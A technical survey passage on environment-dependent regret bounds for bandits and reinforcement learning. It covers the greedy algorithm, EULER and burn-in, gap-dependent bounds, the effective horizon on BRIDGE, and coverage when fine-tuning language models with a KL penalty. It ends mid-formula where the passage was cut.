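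Some linear contextual bandits are self-identifiable and others have decoys. If the options share one β and each option's contexts vary independently in every direction, the rewards of any policy determine β, so the problem is self-identifiable. Even a tiny amount of variation is enough, which helps explain the results from smoothed analysis. But if a feature appears only with one option, such as a new drug, a decoy may give that feature's coefficient the wrong sign, and a learner that avoids the drug will never correct the error. Lipschitz contextual bandits almost always have decoys, because data from one set of contexts and actions is little help in predicting rewards for distant ones.

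Self-identifiability also makes these problems easy for other algorithms. Slivkins and colleagues consider algorithms that stop playing an arm (or a policy, in the contextual case) once the data identifies its mean rewards with high confidence and shows that it is suboptimal. All such algorithms have sublinear regret on self-identifiable problems, so by this standard the greedy algorithm succeeds only where almost any sensible algorithm would.

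That standard only separates linear from sublinear regret, so two algorithms that both succeed can have very different regret at a realistic horizon. With ten arms and Γ = 0.1, the success bound is of order 10,000 log T. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), and K/Γ² is 1,000 in this case. The true probability may be much higher, as in the example with two arms, but the theorem does not show that failures are common enough to matter in practice. For infinite classes, Slivkins and colleagues prove a similar result that leaves some borderline problems undecided.

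A greedy learner can also do well when there are very many good arms, because it can abandon some and still have others. Slivkins and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that proves sublinear regret when, for example, there are far more than √T arms with means drawn uniformly at random.

### The contextual bandit bake-off

The largest test of the greedy algorithm described here is *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018), which turned more than 500 supervised learning datasets into contextual bandits. Each example's features became the context and each possible label became an action. The learner saw only the loss of the label it chose. All the algorithms used linear models and updated them after every example.

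The greedy algorithm's four main competitors were RegCB, Cover-NU, bagging and epsilon-greedy. RegCB computes a confidence interval for each action's loss and picks the action whose interval has the lowest lower bound. Cover-NU trains several policies, encourages the later ones to choose actions that the earlier ones neglect, and randomises among their choices. Bagging trains several policies on resampled data and mixes their choices, which approximates Thompson sampling.

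The table shows the number of datasets on which the greedy algorithm did significantly better than each competitor, minus the number on which it did significantly worse. "Fixed" means Bietti and colleagues chose the settings on other datasets and tuned only the learning rate on each test dataset. "Tuned" means they chose the best settings for each dataset separately.

| Settings | Loss encoding | Datasets | RegCB | Cover-NU | Bagging | Epsilon-greedy |
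|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | −1/0 | 330 | −7 | +10 | +50 | +54 |
| Fixed | 0/1 | 330 | −64 | −17 | +36 | +52 |
| Tuned | −1/0 | 530 | −30 | −93 | −22 | +58 |
| Tuned | 0/1 | 530 | −124 | −150 | −75 | +5 |

The encoding is the pair of numbers that represents a correct and an incorrect choice. Adding a constant to every loss does not change the problem, but it changes how the models learn. Bietti and colleagues suggest that −1/0 usually works better because 0 then stands for a wrong answer, so a learner that is often wrong at first starts with roughly the right prediction. The greedy algorithm's good results depend heavily on the encoding. With fixed settings, it nearly tied with RegCB under one encoding and clearly lost to it under the other.

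The tuned results favour algorithms with many settings, because the comparison keeps only each algorithm's best result. Cover-NU had the most settings and the greedy algorithm had few. A deployed learner cannot rerun the same data to find its best settings, so the results with fixed settings are closer to practice.

The datasets may also have suited the greedy algorithm. Of the 525 with a single correct label per example, 404 had only two labels, and the log T guarantee under covariate diversity also covers two arms. On the 36 held-out datasets with at least ten actions, the greedy algorithm's net lead over epsilon-greedy was only 7, and it trailed Cover-NU by 4. The greedy algorithm did particularly well on datasets where ordinary supervised learning made few errors.

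Bietti and colleagues concluded that robustness to the worst case makes several common methods explore too much, and that methods with little or no deliberate exploration did best. This is evidence that algorithms designed around worst-case bounds waste rounds, which is one of the three senses in which those bounds are too pessimistic. Bietti and colleagues also called for efficient algorithms with first-order bounds, which would exploit easy datasets while still exploring some. FastCB, a later algorithm, is efficient and has a first-order bound under the realizability assumption.

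The study used only shuffled datasets, in which the relation between contexts and losses does not drift. If that relation does drift, an action that the greedy algorithm has stopped choosing may become the best one, and the algorithm may never detect the change.

The greedy algorithm's records are also poor for testing other policies. Importance weighting can estimate how a different policy would have done, but in each context the greedy algorithm gives most actions a probability of zero, so its records contain no outcomes for them. When Bietti and colleagues used each algorithm's records to estimate the loss of a policy that picks actions at random, epsilon-greedy's records gave much more accurate estimates than those of the greedy algorithm, RegCB or Cover-NU. An organisation that wants to compare future policies on past data may therefore need some random exploration even where the greedy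 algorithm has the lowest regret.

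## Environment-dependent bounds for reinforcement learning

A bandit learner can judge an arm by that arm's own results, but when actions change the state, an action's value also depends on what the learner does next. Suppose a treatment at a patient's first visit helps only if the right follow-up comes at the second. A doctor who has not yet found that follow-up will see poor results from the first treatment and may drop it, even though it is the best choice. UCBVI and similar algorithms compute values backwards from the last step, so an error in the value of one state spreads to every state and action that can lead there.

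The gap of an action now depends on the state and the step. In terms of rewards, which most of this work uses,

Δ_h(s, a) = V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, a),

where V*_h and Q*_h are the value function and Q-function of the best policy from step h onwards. A policy's regret in one episode is the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it takes, as in a bandit. But the learner cannot estimate a gap from the results of that action alone, because V* and Q* assume optimal play in all later steps.

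Below, N counts episodes and T = HN counts steps. S counts each state once unless stated otherwise.

### EULER and the variance of the next state's value

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, measure difficulty by how much luck a single step involves. Their maximal conditional value variance is

σ² = max over s, a, h of [Var R(s, a) + Var V*_{h+1}(s′)],

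where R(s, a) is the random reward and s′ the random next state. Randomness counts only if it affects the reward. An action that leads at random to one of ten equally good states adds nothing to σ².

EULER is an optimistic algorithm, like UCBVI. Its bonus for an action has to cover the error in the estimated value of the next state, which the learner computes from p̂, the observed frequencies of the next states. If the learner knew V*, Bernstein's inequality would bound this error by about √(Var V*/n) + H/n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in the current state and the variance is taken under the true transition probabilities.

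The learner does not know those probabilities, so EULER uses the variance under p̂, which adds another term of order H/n. It does not know V* either, so it keeps an upper estimate V⁺ and a lower estimate V⁻ of each state's value and uses V⁺ in the formula. This changes the standard deviation by at most ‖V⁺ − V⁻‖, the root-mean-square difference between the two estimates under p̂. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bonus is

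√(Var V⁺/n) + ‖V⁺ − V⁻‖/√n + H/n.

A simpler bonus of the same type covers the reward.

For example, suppose H = 50, the next state is worth 20 or 22 with equal probability, and n = 10,000. The first term is 0.01 and the last is 0.005. A bonus based only on the range of possible values would be H/√n, or 0.5. The middle term is large only while the values of the likely next states are uncertain, and that uncertainty falls because the learner visits those states often.

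With high probability and up to logarithms, EULER's regret is at most the smaller of

√(σ²SAT) + B and √(G²SAT/H) + B, with B = √S · SAH²(√S + √H),

where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode. EULER does not need to know σ² or G. If each reward is between 0 and 1, G is at most H, and the second bound gives the minimax rate √(HSAT). The first bound alone would not, because σ² can be of order H². Fluctuations that large cannot occur at every step, since the total reward varies by at most G.

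If rewards and transitions are deterministic, every variance in the definition is zero, so σ² = 0 and the leading term vanishes. In the algorithm, p̂ puts all its weight on one next state, so the first part of the bonus is also zero. The remaining parts shrink fast enough that their sum grows only logarithmically. Zanette and Brunskill prove a bound of order SAH² for this case, up to logarithms. A learner that knew the environment was deterministic could try every transition once, with regret of at most order SAH.

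Variance can also be low in environments that look hard. A standard test is a chain of S states with S steps per episode, where the learner must keep moving right to reach the reward and random exploration can take exponentially long. On this chain, EULER's leading term is √(SAN), which for 50 states is 50 times smaller than the worst-case rate of √(S³AN).

### Burn-in

The term B does not depend on σ² and can dominate for a very long time. With 100 states, ten actions and 50 steps per episode,

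B = 10 × 100 × 10 × 2,500 × (10 + 7.07) ≈ 4 × 10⁸.

The minimax term √(HSAT) overtakes B only after about 4 × 10¹² steps. If σ² is small, the leading term takes even longer to overtake B, so low variance helps only in extremely long runs. Regret is at most one per step, so the bound is uninformative for the first 400 million steps. The time before the leading term dominates is called the burn-in.

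Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare the burn-in of several algorithms when the transition probabilities may differ between steps. The minimax rate in this setting is √(H³SAN). The table's last column uses the same sizes as above and omits constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Additional term | Episodes of burn-in | Example |
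|---|---|---|---:|
| UCBVI (2017) | S²AH³ | S³AH³ | 10¹² |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁴ | SAH⁵ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage (2021) | SAH⁶ | SAH⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| MVP, original analysis (2021) | S²AH² | S³AH | 5 × 10⁸ |
| MVP, modified (2023) | none | none | – |

*Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, which is model-free, like Q-learning. Its burn-in is long because of H but grows only linearly in S. An earlier model-free method needed a burn-in of at least S⁶A⁴ times a power of H steps.

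MVP is a model-based optimistic algorithm. Zhang and colleagues modified it and proved a regret bound of order

min{√(H³SAN), HN}

for every N, which matches the lower bound. Earlier analyses of model-based methods needed far more than S² samples because there are about S² transition probabilities to estimate. The new proof handles the dependence between estimated transitions and estimated values more carefully.

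An optimal bound can still be uninformative. No learner can guarantee regret below order HN until about SAH episodes have passed, which is 50,000 in the example. The theorem's bound also has the fifth power of a logarithm inside the square root, so at a failure probability of 5% it drops below HN only after about eight trillion episodes. The result establishes how regret scales with S, A and H, but does not give a useful estimate of how many episodes a problem of this size needs.

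The same algorithm has regret of order √(HSAN · v) + SAH², where v is at most the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the SAH² term is unavoidable. In their deterministic example, the learner has to try about half of all combinations of state, action and step before it can find a good policy.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether burn-in can be removed in EULER's original setting, where the transition probabilities are the same at every step. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) obtains a leading term of √(SAN) in that setting, with rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. EULER already had this leading term, but B grows with H. The new bound does not depend on H, but its additional term is S⁸A³, or 10¹⁹ in the example. Whether this term can be reduced or removed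 is still open.

Some burn-in is unavoidable in problems that never restart. An environment's diameter is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that for any learner there is an environment with diameter at most D in which the learner's regret is at least T/4 for every T up to DSA/32.

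### Gap-dependent bounds

EULER's variance bound still grows as √T in a random environment, even if every bad action is clearly bad. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved a logarithmic bound for a close variant called StrongEuler. Let Δ(s, a) be the smallest gap of action a in state s over all steps, Δ_min the smallest positive gap anywhere, and Z the number of state–action pairs that are optimal at some step. Up to constants and some logarithms, the regret is at most

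[Σ H³/Δ(s, a) + Z·H³/Δ_min + H⁴SA·max(S, H)] · log T,

where the sum covers the actions that are never optimal.

The proof has to separate errors that arise at a state from errors passed back from later states. The surplus at a state and action is the part of the overestimate that arises there. An optimistic learner's regret in an episode is at most the expected sum of the surpluses along its path. The learner takes a suboptimal action only if the surplus there plus the overestimate of later values is at least the action's gap.

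If the surplus is below about Δ/(4H), later overestimates must account for nearly the whole gap. In a step Simchowitz and Jamieson call clipping, the proof can then set this surplus to zero and increase the later surpluses by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. Over H steps, these factors multiply to at most a constant.

For an action with value variance σ², the surplus after n visits is about √(σ²/n), so it stays above Δ/(4H) for about 16H²σ²/Δ² visits. The surpluses over those visits sum to about 8Hσ²/Δ. Since σ² is at most of order H², this sum is at most of order H³/Δ, which accounts for the H³/Δ in the first term.

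An optimal action has a gap of zero, so it has no threshold of its own. The proof uses Δ_min/(2H) instead, which produces the second term. Z is usually about S or larger, so a single tiny gap can add S/Δ_min to the bound. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that the optimistic algorithms known at the time have this problem. In their example, one state has a gap of ε and all the others have gaps of at least 1/2. The sum of the inverse gaps is about S + 1/ε, but the regret of these algorithms is at least of order S/ε. With 100 states and ε = 0.001, S + 1/ε is 1,100 and S/ε is 100,000.

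Optimism can cause this when an action leads at random to many different states. Each state gets a positive bonus, and the bonuses do not cancel when averaged, so the learner has to visit each state many times before the action looks bad. The average of the learner's total rewards could have revealed this much sooner. Haike Xu, Tengyu Ma and Simon Du published an algorithm in 2021 that eliminates actions instead of relying on optimism. Its bound replaces Z with the number of optimal actions in states that have more than one.

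With the sizes used above and all positive gaps equal to 0.1, the first term is about 10⁹ and the third is about 6 × 10¹¹, ignoring logarithms, so the gaps hardly affect the total. StrongEuler also satisfies the √(HSAT) bound, plus a similar additional term, and this bound is better for shorter runs.

### States that only a mistake can reach

The bound above treats a small gap the same wherever it occurs. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a busy junction. Steering may slightly affect how bad the crash is, but the car only needs to learn to stop at the light.

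In the formal example, the right first action gives a total reward of c + ε. The wrong one leads to a second choice, between rewards of ε and 0. The gaps are c at the first choice and ε at the second, so the earlier bounds grow as 1/c + 1/ε. But the learner never needs to find out which second option is better, because both are much worse than the right first action.

Dann and colleagues replace the gap of each pair (s, a) with a return gap, which is the larger of two numbers. The first is the ordinary gap. The second is the average gap per step that a policy has incurred by the time it takes a in s, computed only over visits that involve at least one mistake and minimized over policies. If the learner can reach s and take a only by acting optimally, the return gap is zero and the pair does not contribute to the bound.

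In the example with two steps, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the ordinary inverse gaps add up to about 1,000 and the inverse return gaps to about 10. The regret bound for StrongEuler becomes

Σ σ²(s, a)/Δ′(s, a) · log N,

plus terms that do not grow as a power of the inverse gaps. Here Δ′ is the return gap, the sum covers pairs with Δ′ > 0, and σ²(s, a) is the value variance at that pair. The term in Δ_min has disappeared. This analysis counts the same state at different steps as different states.

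Dann and colleagues also prove lower bounds for consistent learners, using an optimisation problem like the one for structured bandits, with policies in place of arms. If optimal policies visit every state, regret must grow at least as fast as Σ 1/Δ · log N, so ordinary gaps are the right measure in that case. When optimal policies miss some states and transitions are deterministic, the lower bound uses return gaps. This bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of H² and covers only the state-action pairs that no optimal policy visits. In one such environment, regret of order log N/ε is possible, but an optimistic algorithm tuned to the horizon has regret of order S log N/ε.

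Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, combine gaps and variance in a bound for MVP. Consider the total value variance that a policy is expected to meet over an episode, given that the episode passes through a particular state. Let v_c be the largest such total over all policies, states and steps. Up to logarithms, each suboptimal action contributes

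min(H², v_c)/Δ · log N,

and a matching lower bound shows that this is the right order for the sum over suboptimal actions. It improves the earlier H³ to H².

The variance has to be conditional because a rare state can still cause a lot of regret. If a state comes up once in 1,000 episodes, the learner takes 1,000 times as long to find the right action there as it would if the state came up in every episode, but it makes about as many mistakes first. An average over all episodes would give that state almost no weight. The bound still includes a term in Δ_min and an additional term of SAH⁴·max(S, H), so burn-in remains a problem.

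### Finding a good policy

A low-regret learner also produces good policies. Picking at random from the policies it has played achieves the optimal worst-case rate in ε for finding a policy within ε of the best. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) shows that this method can be far from optimal in a particular environment.

In their first example, the best opening action leads to state 1 with probability 1 − p and to state 2 with probability p. A worse opening action always leads to state 2. A low-regret learner rarely takes the worse action, so it sees state 2 in only about a fraction p of episodes. If the gaps in the two states are Δ₁ and Δ₂, it needs on the order of

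1/Δ₁² + 1/(pΔ₂²)

episodes to find the best policy, while a learner that deliberately goes to state 2 needs only 1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂². With p = 0.001 and both gaps equal to 0.1, that is about 100,000 episodes against 200, ignoring logarithms and constants.

Such a learner must decide which states are worth reaching. Wagenmaker and colleagues measure this with the gap-visitation complexity. When every state has a single best action, the version for finding the exact best policy is

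Σ_h min_π max_{s,a} 1/(w_h^π(s, a) · Δ_h(s, a)²),

where w_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at step h. For the best action itself, Δ_h is the gap to the runner-up. Telling the actions in a state apart takes about 1/Δ² visits, and each visit takes about 1/w episodes, so the formula looks for the exploration policy that best serves the most demanding state.

The MOCA algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. It treats each state as a bandit, plays the policy already learned for the later steps, and eliminates actions with low observed returns. To reach the states it still needs, it temporarily sets the reward to 1 for visiting them and 0 otherwise, and runs EULER on this artificial problem. MOCA can estimate hard-to-reach states less accurately because mistakes there have little effect on the policy's value.

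In a second family of examples, which has two steps, any low-regret learner needs at least order S/ε episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, while MOCA needs a number polynomial in S that does not depend on ε. If ε is 2^(−S), the difference is exponential in S. This advantage depends on requiring very high accuracy. In the first example, choosing wrongly in state 2 reduces the expected reward per episode by only pΔ₂, or 0.0001. MOCA's worst-case guarantee also exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about H², and its theorem has a further polynomial term.

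### Losses chosen by an adversary

The results so far assume fixed reward distributions. Li and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the losses in each episode, but they assume the transition probabilities are fixed and known. They count the same state at different steps as different states, so S is up to H times as large as before.

Their main algorithm chooses an occupancy measure, which gives the probability q(s, a) that an episode passes through state s and takes action a. The expected loss of an episode is then Σ q(s, a)ℓ(s, a), as in a bandit, but the probabilities must be consistent with the transitions from one step to the next. The algorithm uses follow-the-regularised-leader with a log barrier and the prediction-based loss estimates from the bandit case, with q(s, a) in place of the probability of playing an arm.

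Li and colleagues adapt the bandit measures L*, Q and V to reinforcement learning. L* is the total expected loss of the best fixed policy. Q∞ is the sum of the largest squared differences between the losses and a fixed baseline at each step of an episode. V₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in all the losses between episodes. For random losses, W is the largest expected sum of loss variances in one episode under any policy. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

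| Measure | Largest value | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* | HN | √(SAL*) | √(SAL*) |
| Q∞ | HN/4 | √(SAQ∞) | √(SAQ∞) |
| V₁ | SA(N − 1) | √(SAV₁) | √(HV₁) |
| WN (random losses) | HN/4 | √(SAWN) | √(SAWN) |

Each upper bound has an additional term of order HSA log N. The first three lower bounds use the same construction as the path-length lower bound for bandits. The path-length bounds differ by a factor of √(SA/H), and there is a similar unexplained factor for bandits.

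The algorithm also satisfies a bound with HN − L* in place of L*. Its regret guarantee therefore improves both when the best policy almost always succeeds and when it almost always fails. The algorithm does not require knowledge of L* in advance.

If the losses are random with fixed means, the regret is also at most of order Σ H²/Δ · log N, plus the additional term, and Δ_min does not appear separately. Users can get the path-length bound by predicting each loss from a running average that favours recent observations. Using the plain average instead gives up that bound but replaces one factor of H in the gap-based bound with a variance. Li and colleagues do not prove both results for a single version of the algorithm.

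These bounds have a burn-in too, even though the learner knows the transitions. With 100 states at each of 50 steps and ten actions, S is 5,000 and HSA is 2.5 million. Ignoring constants, the additional term is larger than the worst-case value of the leading term for about the first 44 million episodes, so during that time a small L* can improve the overall bound by at most a factor of about two.

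Optimising over all occupancy measures is slow for large problems. Li and colleagues therefore also give a policy-optimisation algorithm, which updates the action probabilities in each state separately. It adds a bonus for states that the current policy rarely visits. The leading terms of its regret bounds in the four measures are larger by a factor of about H.

### Unknown transitions

When the learner does not know the transitions, it cannot compute q exactly, and errors in q affect every loss estimate. These errors do not disappear when the losses are small or steady, so a data-dependent bound has to control them separately.

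For fixed loss distributions, this problem is largely solved. Zhang and colleagues prove a first-order bound of order √(H²SAL*) + SAH² for unknown transitions, where S is the number of states, each counted once. The leading term is about √H times the leading term for known transitions.

For adversarial losses, even the general rates differ more between known and unknown transitions. Li and colleagues cite regret of order √(HSAN) for known transitions and √(H²S²AN) for unknown ones. They note that a 2020 method by Chung-Wei Lee and colleagues, which also optimises over occupancy measures, has a first-order bound with unknown transitions. It is an open problem to extend that method to second-order, path-length and variance bounds, or to guarantees for both random and adversarial losses. Li and colleagues also list first-order bounds for policy optimisation as open, but *Policy Optimization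 Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, also from 2026, makes progress on them.

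## The starting policy and the success of random exploration

UCBVI and EULER seek out states and actions that they have seldom tried, but most practical reinforcement learning does not. Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy or the Q-function with a neural network, and its standard algorithms explore by choosing actions randomly. PPO samples actions from its current policy and makes the ones that did better than expected more likely. DQN applies epsilon-greedy to its estimated Q-values. Both begin by acting almost at random.

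In the worst case, the number of episodes a learner needs grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose a deterministic environment offers A actions at each of H steps, and only one of the A^H action sequences earns a reward. A learner gets no hint of that sequence until it plays it. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that any learner needs about A^H/2 episodes for an even chance of solving every environment of this size. With three actions and 50 steps, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have these dimensions, yet PPO and DQN each found an optimal policy for them in under 1.5 million steps.

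### What random play reveals

To find out what makes such environments easy, Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE. It lists every state, transition and reward in 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 small gridworlds. The largest have tens of millions of states. These tables let them solve each environment exactly and compare the solution with what PPO learned in five million steps.

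The best predictor they found is whether it is optimal to always take the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy, which picks every action with equal probability. This Q-value is the average total reward from taking the action and then acting at random until the episode ends. The condition holds in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

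Random play can be informative even if it seldom succeeds. In a maze, for example, a step towards the exit makes random wandering more likely to reach the exit in time. The random policy's Q-values are therefore higher for steps towards the exit.

An environment can have this property and still be hard. This happens when only one action sequence earns a reward. The right first action has a random-policy Q-value of 1/A^(H−1) and the others have zero, so the ranking is correct, but a learner would need an enormous number of random episodes to see the difference. A useful measure of difficulty therefore has to include the number of episodes needed.

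### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues get such a measure from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). GORP has two settings, a search depth k and a number of rollouts m, and it chooses the actions of an episode one at a time. At each step, it tries all A^k possible sequences of the next k actions, running m episodes for each sequence. These episodes begin with the actions already chosen, continue with the sequence and end with random actions. GORP then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward.

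With k = 1, GORP estimates the random policy's Q-values and acts on them. A larger k helps when those values are misleading, because GORP then searches the next few actions exhaustively before relying on random play.

GORP plays A^k·m episodes of H steps for each of the H actions it chooses, so the total number of steps is

H² · A^k · m = H² · A^(k + log_A m).

The effective horizon H_eff is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP then needs H²·A^(H_eff) steps. The exponent is H_eff rather than the episode length H, which greatly reduces the number of steps when H_eff is much smaller than H.

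The number of rollouts depends on a gap, as in a bandit. Let Q be an action's random-policy Q-value, V* the largest total reward still available, and Δ the difference between the best and second-best Q-values in that state. If rewards are never negative, the variance of a rollout's total reward is at most Q·V*. Telling the actions apart therefore takes about Q·V*/Δ² rollouts. For k = 1 and up to a logarithmic term, this gives

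H_eff ≤ 1 + max log_A(Q·V*/Δ²),

where the maximum is over the states that an optimal policy visits and the actions there.

When only one sequence of actions earns a reward, Q and Δ are both 1/A^(H−1) and V* is 1, so the bound is H, which is no improvement on the full horizon. If instead every correct action earns a reward of 1 until the first mistake, and no action earns a reward after that, Q is at most 2, Δ is at least 1 and V* is at most H, so the bound is 1 + log_A(2H). With three actions and 50 steps, this is about 5.2.

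Moving all those rewards to the end of the episode does not change the bound, because a rollout always runs to the end. For Freeway, the bound with its logarithmic term is 10.2, which corresponds to about 180 million steps. That is over 100 times what PPO and DQN needed, but 17 orders of magnitude below the worst case.

### How well the effective horizon predicts results

The table compares several theoretical bounds with the number of steps PPO needed on BRIDGE. The correlation is between the ranking of environments by each bound and their ranking by PPO's actual number of steps. The median ratio shows how far the bound was from the actual number, in either direction. Both columns cover only the environments that PPO solved. Accuracy is the share of all environments in which the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed, using the best cut-off for that bound.

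| Predictor | Correlation | Median ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst case, H·A^H/2 | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Search depth needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Strategic exploration, SAH | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's actual number of steps | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

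PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would be right 61% of the time. The worst-case bound is barely more accurate. The bound for strategic exploration is close to the actual numbers but ranks the environments poorly, as expected, since PPO does not explore strategically. The effective horizon ranks them by difficulty for PPO about as well as DQN's results do.

For DQN, the effective horizon again had the highest correlation, 0.74. Its accuracy in predicting success was 86%, only slightly better than the 85% reached by two of the earlier bounds.

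The evidence is correlational. PPO and DQN do not run GORP, and an environment could be easy for all three algorithms for some other reason. Laidlaw and colleagues shortened many of the games to between 10 and 200 steps so that they could list all the states. Computing the effective horizon requires that list, so practitioners can use the measure to explain results after the fact, but not to predict how long a new problem will take. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar states.

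Deterministic environments are a special case too, since a fixed list of actions can solve them. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studied random versions of the BRIDGE environments, which had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still earned at least 95% of the optimal reward.

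GORP fails in such environments because it cannot return to the same state to average its rollouts. The new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network that takes a state and action and predicts the total reward of random play. For depths above 1, it trains further networks, each predicting the reward of an action followed by the best next action according to the previous network. The number of steps it needs is again exponential only in an effective horizon, now defined as k + log_A(1/Δ²).

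PPO solved 96 of the 155 random environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. However, the researchers searched for the best k and m in each environment separately and tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning and do not claim that it is as practical as PPO or DQN.

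GORP can also use a non-random policy for its rollouts. In another experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pre-trained policies in 82 of the original environments and used the same policies for GORP's rollouts. The effective horizon, recalculated with these policies, predicted how much they would help PPO. A good starting policy can therefore make an environment easy even if an agent that started by playing randomly would learn nothing there.

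### Coverage in language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so reinforcement learning from uniformly random text would never find a correct proof. In practice, training starts from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and for many problems this model sometimes gives a correct answer. Coverage is the probability that a starting policy gives to good behaviour.

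If one response is correct with probability p, then k independent responses include a correct one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a 2% chance of being correct, pass@64 is 73%. If the chance is 0.001%, pass@64 is 0.06%, and reaching 73% takes about 129,000 samples.

This matters for training because common methods, such as GRPO, learn only from differences in reward between the model's own responses. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the responses are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

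Training usually also penalises the model for moving away from its starting policy π₀. The objective is

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where KL(π, π₀) is the divergence of the trained policy π from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of a response y to a prompt x by an exponential in its reward:

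π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by the largest ratio between these two policies,

C = max π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x),

over all prompts and responses. A large C means poor coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

Suppose a correct response has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0, with β = 0.1. If the starting model succeeds 2% of the time, the best penalised policy succeeds 99.8% of the time, and C is about 50. If the starting model succeeds only 0.001% of the time, the best penalised policy succeeds just 18% of the time, and C is about 18,000. Poor coverage makes good answers harder to find and lowers the success rate of the best penalised policy.

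### When coverage is necessary

Foster and colleagues count the rewards the learner asks for, for example from a human grader, separately from the responses it samples from the model. In their setting, each response has d known features, and differences in reward are a linear function of those features. An algorithm called XPO then needs only about d²/ε² rewards to get within ε of the best penalised policy, however poor the coverage. But XPO has to solve an optimisation problem for which no efficient method is known.

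Sampling is different. Foster and colleagues prove that unless an algorithm asks for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, it may need a number of samples of order

min(C, e^(1/(2β))),

provided that d is at least 1/β³. In the proof, a single hidden response has a high reward. The learner can draw about C samples from the starting model until that response turns up. Alternatively, it can adjust the model's parameters in the hope of making the response likely, but it would have to search a space that grows exponentially with d.

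The SpannerSampling algorithm shows that good coverage is also sufficient in this linear setting. It first draws many pairs of responses from the starting model, and requests rewards only when the difference between a pair's features is unlike those it has already collected. The number of requests is limited by d, so drawing more pairs does not increase the number of rewards requested.

In the second phase, SpannerSampling repeatedly estimates the reward function and samples responses in proportion to π₀(y|x)·exp(estimated reward/β). To sample, it draws about C responses from the starting model and accepts one with a probability that increases with its estimated reward. For comparisons with too little data, it sets the estimate to zero, because an overestimate there could make sampling require far more computation.

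Up to logarithmic factors, SpannerSampling needs d²/(β·min(ε, β)) rewards, and the number of samples it needs is the square of the number of rewards times C/β². With d = 10 features, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 50, it needs 10,000 rewards and 5 × 10¹¹ samples. The theorem shows that polynomial numbers of rewards and samples are enough, but these numbers are far too large to guide a real training run.

Exploring token by token can help more than any change to these constants. If the best policy doubles the starting probability of each of 100 tokens in a response, C is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, while the largest ratio for a single token is only 2. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose complexity is polynomial in this single-token ratio. Like MOCA, it works backwards from the last step, and it can restart from any partial response. The algorithm requires the best policy to have the assumed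 linear form at every token, which does not follow from a linear reward for the whole response.

### Logarithmic regret under the penalty

The penalty also changes how regret grows. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, compare the learner with the best policy for the penalised objective. For a contextual bandit with T rounds, their optimistic algorithm has regret of order

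(1/β) · D · log(NT),

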